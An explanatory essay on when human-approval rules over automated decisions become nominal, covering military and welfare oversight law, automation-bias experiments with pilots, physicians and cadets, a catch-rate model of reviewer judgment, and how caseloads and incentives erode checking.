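# Human approval in name only: how control can pass to machines without detection

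## What a human-approval rule asks for, and how it can be met in name only

A human-approval rule is a law, policy or company procedure under which a machine's recommendation takes effect only once a person has accepted it. Armies apply such rules to targets, and welfare offices apply them to benefit claims. The machine will sometimes be wrong, and a person who looks at each case should catch some of the mistakes. These rules are common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require a person to take part in an algorithm's decisions or oversee them. But people can keep approving recommendations after they have stopped judging them, and then the machine is making the decisions in practice, even though the rule is still in force and a person still signs off.

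In a hypothetical case, a program in a welfare office scores a benefit claim and recommends refusal. The recommendation appears on a caseworker's screen with the claimant's name, the score and perhaps a line explaining why. The caseworker clicks "approve", and the software sends the refusal letter.

The click shows only that someone using the caseworker's account pressed a button after the recommendation appeared and before the letter went out. It would be the same whether the caseworker read the whole file and agreed with the recommendation, approved it out of habit without opening the file, or saw a mistake but did not dare to send the case back.

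### In the loop and on the loop

The welfare office's arrangement, in which the system may not act until a person approves, is usually called a *human in the loop*. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate and the watcher to a switch. They draw the line between levels 5 and 6 of an automation scale from the engineering literature of 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves"; at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". If the person does nothing, the machine waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

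For that reason, the gate is the safer design when the reviewer is absent. It offers much less protection when the reviewer is present but inattentive, because clicking takes hardly more effort than not clicking. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as "in the loop" however routine it has become. The phrase describes how the process is set up, not how good the check is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to it for this reason in *Humanwashing*. They coined the title by analogy with "greenwashing" to describe using the phrase to make a system sound safe when nobody has shown that the human has any effect.

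The equipment also does not determine which arrangement is in use, because the same drone can fit either label depending on what its owners permit it to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes the Altius drones of the American arms maker Anduril. These drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop.

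A third term, *decision-support system*, covers software that recommends, ranks or drafts a decision which a person then formally takes. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who sees a risk score before ruling on parole and weighs it against the law, the case and her own impressions. The term also covers software that prepares the whole refusal and leaves the caseworker only a button to click.

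### What the main rules require

The best-known military rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires weapon systems to be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. This requirement applies to the design, so a weapon with a clear display and a working "refuse" button can meet it even if no operator ever refuses anything. The directive also requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war.

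How much judgment is "appropriate" remains open. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new directive repeated the ambiguous sentence from 2012 instead of clarifying it. The vagueness is at least partly deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. The directive also does not require a person to approve every strike. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and the directive describes such weapons as able to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

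That wording may soon be dropped. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline fell around 3 September. No finished update seems to have been reported by early October, though the Pentagon does not always announce such updates. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable" and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. A human on the loop satisfies that definition without anyone having to approve anything beforehand.

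According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure. The new doctrine describes having a human in the loop as current practice and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns future systems and the second current ones. But the official's assurance covers only a person's presence, which some critics no longer consider sufficient. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

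In the international talks on autonomous weapons, the corresponding phrase is *meaningful human control*, which means that people should decide on the use of force with enough information, time and power to refuse. Some states and campaigners demand this, but no treaty contains it. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 policy paper on British unmanned systems, which called for such control "over individual attacks". A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General collected states' views on what the phrase should include. People should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings, and they should be able to exercise the judgment that the law of war requires, limit the targets, area and duration, change the mission, and switch the system off. Nearly all of these are abilities, which an operator could have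 without using them.

The United States objects to the whole approach. It holds that "a focus on 'control' would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", and that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. Its allies use other terms. The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, quotes "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. A stricter reading of meaningful human control, which the Lieber Institute article takes from two scholars, requires that the system's behaviour "covary with moral reasons of a human agent". The outcome would therefore have been different if the person had had good reason to refuse. Someone who approves everything cannot pass that test, however well the display and the "refuse" button are designed.

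European law has the clearest contrast between requiring a person and requiring that the person judge. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing". If "solely" is read literally, involving one person at any stage takes the decision outside the article, which gives an organisation a legal reason to keep an approver even if the approver does nothing. Regulators and courts have read it less literally. Wilson and colleagues quote the British data-protection regulator's view that "human input needs to be meaningful", and Baum and Laux note a ruling of the EU's highest court, in the *SCHUFA* case, that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision. A human signature later in the process therefore does not guarantee that the decision falls outside Article 22.

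Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires that people be able to ensure high-risk AI systems are "effectively overseen". Baum and Laux take this to mean that an overseer must be properly prepared, consciously monitor the system and be able to step in, so that the risk actually falls. On their reading, an approver who clicks through everything may satisfy the wording of Article 22 and still fail Article 14. They add that a well-prepared overseer on the loop may protect people better than such an approver in the loop. This is their interpretation, and a court might disagree, but it follows the texts closely.

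Article 22, as worded, requires that a person be involved. Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons leave room for human judgment and that the people who use them take care. Most versions of meaningful human control require a person who has the means to judge. Only Article 14 makes the effectiveness of oversight part of the duty, and Baum and Laux concede that there is no agreed threshold for how effective it must be.

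### Measuring whether a reviewer judges

Suppose a machine makes many recommendations and someone later establishes which were wrong. The *machine error rate*, e, is the share that were wrong. Two more rates are enough to describe the reviewer's judgment. The *catch rate*, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

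The second quantity, f, is necessary because a reviewer can reach a catch rate (h) of 100% by rejecting every recommendation without judging any of them. Review adds information only if h exceeds f, that is, if the reviewer is more likely to refuse a wrong recommendation than a right one. When h is clearly above f, the check is a *substantive review*. When the two are equal, approval does not depend on whether the machine is right, and the check is *nominal approval*.

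Errors that get past the reviewer make up a share e(1 − h) of all recommendations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, so that e is 5%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors (h = 0.8) stops 40 and leaves 10. A reviewer with h = 0 leaves all 50, the same number as with no review. The table adds a false-alarm rate of 2% for the careful reviewer, and a third reviewer who rejects 6% of cases at random.

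| Reviewer | h | f | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Errors left | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each case | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 | 19 | 10 | 94.1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Rejects at random | 0.06 | 0.06 | 3 | 57 | 47 | 94.0% |

The *agreement rate* in the last column is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer approves. It is the easiest figure to get from a system, but it is nearly the same for the careful reviewer and the random one, while the number of errors they let through differs clearly. Random rejection lowers the number of errors from 50 to 47 only because it rejects a small share of all recommendations, right or wrong. Of the 940 recommendations that the random reviewer approves, 47 are wrong, which is still 5%. In general, the odds that a recommendation is wrong are e/(1 − e) before review. Among approved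 recommendations, those odds are multiplied by (1 − h)/(1 − f), which is below one only when h is greater than f.

These figures depend on there being a right answer that someone can eventually find, which is a reasonable assumption for a benefit claim but often a doubtful one for a target in a war. A low h doesn't prove that a reviewer is lazy, because a diligent reviewer may have nothing on the screen that would reveal the mistake. Lawmakers also put people into such systems for reasons other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of role, among them preserving the dignity of the person concerned, providing someone to hold accountable and adding friction. A reviewer with h equal to f is worthless as a check on the machine but may still serve some of these other purposes.

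War on the Rocks raises a different objection, that discussions of loops place human judgment at the wrong stage. Even conventional weapons do not get continuous human oversight after launch, so on this view the judgment that counts is the commander's decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. The objection is fair for a missile in flight. It is weaker where a rule has put a person at the last step to catch what earlier steps missed, because good judgment at those earlier steps lowers e but does not raise h.

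### Three situations behind the same signature

A reviewer who checks every recommendation can still approve many in a row because they agree with them. If the machine is right 95% of the time, about 36% of batches of twenty recommendations will contain no errors, and a perfect reviewer will approve every item in those batches.

It can also come from a reviewer who used to check but has drifted into agreeing, without anyone having decided on the change. The machine was right so often that reading the files rarely turned up a mistake, so he read less and less until he was only glancing at them. *Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, in place of one's own check. Such a reviewer may sincerely believe he would notice a serious mistake.

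An organisation may want only the signature, because the rule requires a name in the file and a name is easy to get. It allows the reviewer a few seconds per case, or gives the job to someone who has no authority to refuse. In that case, the reviewer may know that the approval is empty.

Baum and Laux observe that a watcher on the loop who pays attention and does not step in has changed nothing about the output but has still certified it, because the watcher would have prevented a defective one. The same is true of a careful approver. The drifted reviewer and the hollow post that the organisation has set up provide no such assurance. In both cases h has fallen to f, and a wrong recommendation goes through as easily as a right one. Both therefore count as lost control, even if the caseworker meant well, because good intentions do not help a claimant who receives one of the 50 wrongful refusals.

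One can accept all this and still object to treating the two cases alike. The objection is right about the word *defection*, which means knowingly breaking a rule one has agreed to while others keep it, here while claiming to keep it. The organisation that wants only the signature knows it is breaking the rule. The tired caseworker does not, so calling his lapse a defection wrongly accuses him of bad faith. The objection is also right about remedies. Rest, training or a lighter caseload might help a reviewer whose attention has drifted, but would do nothing about an employer who prefers inattention.

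Drift and defection are harder to separate than the objection requires, however. An organisation that learns its reviewers have stopped catching errors, and changes nothing because they still sign, has moved from drift to defection without giving an order. Whether it has also broken a rule depends on the rule's wording. If the rule requires only that the decision not rest "solely" on a machine, the organisation can argue that it has complied.

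## Automation bias: what experiments show about people who check machines

In ordinary work, it is hard to measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, because nobody knows at the time of approval which ones are wrong. In an experiment, researchers choose which advice will be wrong and can count how often people follow it. Psychologists began running such experiments in the 1990s with simulated cockpits, and medical researchers now run them with doctors and chatbots. Wrong advice usually makes people less accurate, by anywhere from almost nothing to about sixty percentage points. In some experiments, though, the bigger problem was that people ignored correct advice.

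### Commission and omission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a caseworker approves a refusal that the claimant's file contradicts. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alarm, as when the caseworker pays a fraudulent claim that the program did not flag. The catch rate covers both if a missing alarm counts as a recommendation to do nothing. A watcher on the loop is more exposed to omission errors than an approver in the loop, because the watcher may look up only when an alarm sounds, while the approver always has a recommendation to examine.

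In a classic 1999 experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, watching gauges and responding to events. Some students also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the computer, unlike the gauges, could fail. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges responded to 97% of the same events. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, so they caught roughly 35% of these mistakes.

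### How checking declines

A caseworker who sees "refuse" on the screen before opening the file starts from refusal. She looks for reasons against it in the file, which is a narrower task than working out what the claimant is owed. Psychologists call this anchoring. It also shortens the search for other evidence, because a reviewer who already has an answer has less reason to keep reading. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the standard account of this, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who argued that people have limited attention and withdraw it from whatever seems to be working. In the studies they reviewed, people under heavy mental load were especially likely to skip the independent check. People also defer more when advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education.

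A run of correct advice builds trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review of earlier experiments by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Dell'Acqua saw something similar among recruiters and called it "falling asleep at the wheel". According to the summary of his results in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better. The catch rate, h, can therefore fall as the machine error rate, e, falls.

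Even people who keep looking miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this without AI in their 2005 paper *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Their volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as a luggage screener searches for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, they gave up each search sooner.

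If the same rates held for people who check a machine, a machine that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases would leave 16 errors after review, and one that is wrong in 10 would leave 3. The second machine would still leave fewer errors in total, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of its errors, 70% instead of 84%. It is uncertain how well these rates carry over, because spotting a tool in a picture is a different task from finding the flaw in a reasoned refusal.

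### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The strongest recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers and recruit practising professionals to judge them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described a trial to measure how much a chatbot's errors affect doctors' diagnoses in *Trust or Verify?*, and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

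Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, it came to about 28 points in each. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice in those three cases rather than harm from bad advice.

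Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated the two effects by having 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answer 16 questions before seeing any advice. The physicians then saw the answers from CORA, a research system in which a language model cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

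CORA's advice raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers lost. In 48 decisions the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, and physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 64.6%. Chanda and colleagues note that blind deference would have brought that figure close to zero. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it.

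The numbers are small, and the researchers compared cases by what each physician thought of the sources rather than varying the citations. An unusually plausible wrong answer might both persuade the physician and make its sources look better, in which case removing the citations would change less than the comparison suggests. Still, the physicians in those 23 cases had looked at the evidence offered and mistakenly found it convincing, so an instruction to "check the sources" would not have prevented their error.

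A trial with pathologists gives the most reassuring result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) presents an AI model for diagnosing lung tissue and reports how pathologists performed with and without it. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Those 12 are 0.2% of all assisted readings but 10% of those in which the model was wrong, so the low total is due in large part to the model's accuracy. Even 10% is far below the losses in most other experiments. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 90%, because they may have made some of the same mistakes on their own.

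### How much experience protects

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of experience directly, using an older design and a simulated AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls their study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

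Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the two figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for the very experienced they were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the table, a departure from a right suggestion counts as a false alarm, and a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a catch. The catch rates are minimums, because a reader might have rejected a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong category.

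| Readers | False-alarm rate (f) | Catch rate (h), at least |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% |

The two rates are almost equal for the inexperienced readers. Unless many of them rejected wrong suggestions in favour of other wrong ratings, their approval was close to nominal, even though no employer had asked them to approve without checking. The very experienced readers did review the suggestions substantively, but their accuracy also fell by 37 points.

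A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar gradient by experience among nine readers who looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain. The AI marked some aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings are too few to show that long experience makes a reader immune to automation bias, especially since Dratsch and colleagues recorded losses in accuracy among their very experienced readers.

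### People who distrust correct advice

The opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, is a tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgment. A trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) seems to show it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that they gave 50 physicians up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Those with access evidently left much of its ability unused, though some may have asked it poor questions rather than distrusted its answers.

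Later trials found more benefit. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used AI as either a first or a second opinion did better than those who used conventional resources. But physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Chanda's dermatologists also left good advice unused, failing to adopt CORA's answer in about 36% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right.

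Under-use matters for a human-approval rule because false alarms can cancel out the errors a reviewer catches. When a decision has two possible outcomes and a rejection reverses the machine's answer, review corrects a share e × h of all cases and spoils a share (1 − e) × f, where e is the machine's error rate, h is the reviewer's catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 2% of correct answers improves the results, correcting 4% of cases and spoiling 1.9%. If the machine is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 1.6% and spoils almost 2%, making the results slightly worse. Where a rejection only triggers a second look, false alarms do less harm and the reviewer remains useful at lower machine error rates.

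*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch and leave control to the machine, because manual corrections make crashes more likely. In the best-known disaster attributed to people wrongly overruling a machine, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

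### Civilians and cadets on a military task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured both faults in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

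Willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. After controls for other differences, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge is the riskiest amount. But these estimates include switches to both right and wrong advice, so they measure deference rather than error. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had little judgment of their own to give up.

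In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers much less often. The rates are 14% against 23% in the paper's summary statistics, but 6.5% against 11.6% in its discussion. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the advice came from a tested adviser and in 4.6% when it did not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

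Kahn and colleagues read this as evidence that cadets are less prone to automation bias and that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove the cause. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets had better grounds for keeping their first answer, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians got 52%. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those the course director invited, and they took the test three years after the civilians.

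### What reduces the bias

An obvious remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This should prevent anchoring, but the recent trials don't cleanly measure how much it helps. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, and the physicians still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. No group saw the advice first, so the trial can't show whether answering first lowered that number. Everett and colleagues tested both orders, and participants did better with either one than with conventional resources.

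Having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer has a more certain benefit for measurement, because researchers can see who changed their mind. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counted an answer as biased whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That method cannot distinguish a trainee who followed the AI from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

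Explanations have a poor record as a safeguard. In an experiment described in *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. A fluent explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it also makes the machine's answer more persuasive.

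The format of an explanation seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary of their results, radiologists were most accurate when given step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One plausible reason is that a list, unlike step-by-step reasoning, gives readers no steps to check for errors.

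General training in AI does not prevent the bias. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour AI course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. General warnings do not seem very effective either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

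Warnings about the particular case work better. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating computed from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The gain is about half of how much wrong advice had lowered physicians' scores in the team's first trial, though that trial used a different chatbot and different participants.

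The physicians may have improved by following the light rather than by exercising more judgment. If so, the arrangement works as long as the other models disagree with the chatbot when it is wrong. A mistake that all the models share would get a green light.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a similar flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Those who expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. This suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what reviewers expect to answer for. An office that holds its caseworkers accountable only for their backlog does not recreate the conditions that reduced errors in the study.

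### From the laboratory to the job

Experiments contain far more machine errors than most real work does. In both of Qazi and colleagues' trials, half of the advice in the flawed sets was wrong, and Dratsch's radiologists received wrong advice in 30% of cases after the trust-building ones. The lung model was wrong in only 2.3% of readings. Researchers need many errors to get usable numbers from a few dozen participants. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studies this problem by examining how radiologists respond to a set of mammograms in which half show cancer, a far higher share than screening produces. If the rare-target effect applies to machine errors, reviewers at work will catch a smaller share of them than participants do in a laboratory.

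In other respects, professionals at work have an advantage over participants in experiments. Most randomised trials of AI diagnosis use written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, but a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order another test. Data from a Danish job agency also suggest that people can contribute something beyond a machine's suggestions when they are free to act. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies for which recruiters could consult an AI's list of candidates or ignore it. The selections with the best gender balance came from recruiters who looked through the list and then searched further themselves. However, the recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs for which they used it may have differed from the others, and gender balance does not measure how well people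 catch errors.

The vigilance that volunteers show in a short experiment is also probably close to the most an employer can expect over months of checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had four small groups of experts check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Many went through the answers one by one and found this method ineffective and frustrating, even in a session that short.

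Results from one profession also transfer poorly to others. According to the review for sonographers, no experiment has yet exposed them to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, and its advice to them extrapolates from work on mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology slides. The gap between experiment and practice is wider for soldiers. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in the military as limited, and their own cadets were students in their early twenties who sorted pictures of aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. An officer who approves real targets has more training and far more at stake, but may also have seen months of apparently correct recommendations, with no reliable way to learn which were wrong.

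## What reviewers and their employers gain by approving without checking

An office that must have a person approve every refusal still chooses how many reviewers to employ. That number and the caseload limit how much thought each case can get, however well trained and honest the reviewers are.

### Seconds per case

The average time available for each case is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of cases. Ten people on eight-hour shifts work a total of 288,000 seconds a day. That gives them 288 seconds per case, or nearly five minutes, if they handle 1,000 cases a day, and about 29 seconds if they handle 10,000. These are upper limits, since people also take breaks, answer questions and wait for files to load.

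An outsider can use caseload and staffing figures to show that proper checks aren't happening, without watching anyone work. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 1,000 cases a day need 21 reviewers and 10,000 need 209. An office with 10,000 cases a day and ten reviewers therefore cannot be spending ten minutes on each. Ample time is much weaker evidence that checks are happening, because reviewers who have five minutes for a case may still spend five seconds on it.

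Military planners hope for decision rates that would leave reviewers about as little time. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, on a system that could let small army teams make up to "1,000 tactical decisions an hour". If ten people shared those decisions equally, each would have 36 seconds per decision. The figure is for what might be possible, not what any team has done, and not every tactical decision is a strike.

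Faster software can leave reviewers short of time even when nobody cuts staff. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools to "compress the time" between gathering intelligence and giving commanders options, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The Pentagon said the system would not select or strike targets by itself. But if options arrive faster and the same people must judge them, they have less time for each one, unless the commander sets some aside.

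The design of the screen can make refusing slower than approving. Suppose approval takes one click, while refusal requires a written reason that takes three minutes. If a reviewer had 1,000 cases a day, 50 of them wrong, and caught every error, writing reasons would take 150 minutes of her eight-hour shift. That would leave her about 20 seconds to read each case. A colleague who approved the 50 wrong cases would have about 29 seconds for each case, or could go home early. Requiring reasons for refusals is still sensible, because it discourages arbitrary refusals and lets someone else examine the reviewer's grounds. The office could also require a reason for every approval, but reviewers could paste in the same sentence each time.

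### When checking pays the reviewer

Suppose that checking a case costs the reviewer an amount c, in effort or in trouble with a manager who wants the backlog cleared, and that catching an error is worth B to her. With e as the machine error rate and h as her catch rate when she does check, checking pays on average when

e × h × B > c.

B and c can be in any units, as long as both use the same one. With h = 0.8, B = 50 and c = 1, the expected gain from checking one case is 40 × e, which exceeds c only if the machine's error rate, e, is above 2.5%. Once the machine errs less often than that, the reviewer loses by checking.

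B is the reviewer's own gain, which may be far smaller than the claimant's. Suppose that catching a wrongful refusal is worth 1,000 once we include the claimant's unpaid rent and the cost of an appeal. Checking is then worthwhile overall as long as the machine's error rate is above 0.125%. Between 0.125% and 2.5%, checking would benefit everyone taken together but not the reviewer.

Employers influence B, often without meaning to. If nobody tells reviewers which of their refusals were justified, reviewers may gain little beyond private satisfaction from catching an error. At B = 10, checking is no longer worthwhile for the reviewer once the error rate drops below 12.5%. False alarms also raise the threshold. If she wrongly rejects 2% of correct recommendations, and each wrong rejection means a loss of 10 to her in complaints and rework, the original threshold of 2.5% rises to about 3%.

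Few caseworkers do this calculation, and many check files because they believe it is their job. The formula can include conscience as part of B, but then it explains little about any one person. It is more useful for showing which changes make checking less attractive to people in general. One such change is a more accurate machine, which experiments on automation bias have shown also weakens attention for psychological reasons.

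The reviewer also has to guess the machine's error rate, e, and she learns about it mainly from the errors she finds. Once she stops checking, she finds no more errors, so her estimate stays low even if the machine gets worse. If the true rate later rose to 20%, she would gain a lot by checking, but she would have no reason to start again until complaints reached her.

### Better machines, less control

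The next table shows what happens with one reviewer as engineers improve the machine, using the same values of h, B and c. She is assumed to check if and only if she gains more by checking than by approving without checking.

| Machine error rate (e) | Expected gain from checking a case | Does she check? | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | Yes | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.0 | Yes | 1.0% |
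| 3% | 1.2 | Yes | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.8 | No | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.4 | No | 1.0% |

The share of wrong decisions falls from 2% in the first row to 1% in the last, even though the reviewer has stopped judging. Most claimants are better off. This is a problem for anyone who defends human approval as a way to prevent mistakes.

In the middle of the table, the share of wrong decisions more than triples when the machine's error rate falls from 3% to 2%, because the reviewer stops checking. The machine alone would need an error rate of 0.6% to match what the two achieved together at 3%. In a real office the change would be more gradual, since reviewers differ in how much they care and would not all stop checking at once.

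There is also evidence that adding people can worsen a good machine's results. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combining the two lowered performance when the AI outperformed the people and improved it otherwise. An employer with a very accurate machine could fairly cite this as a reason to drop the reviewer, but it is a poor reason to keep one who does nothing, because the employer would then be claiming a protection it does not believe in.

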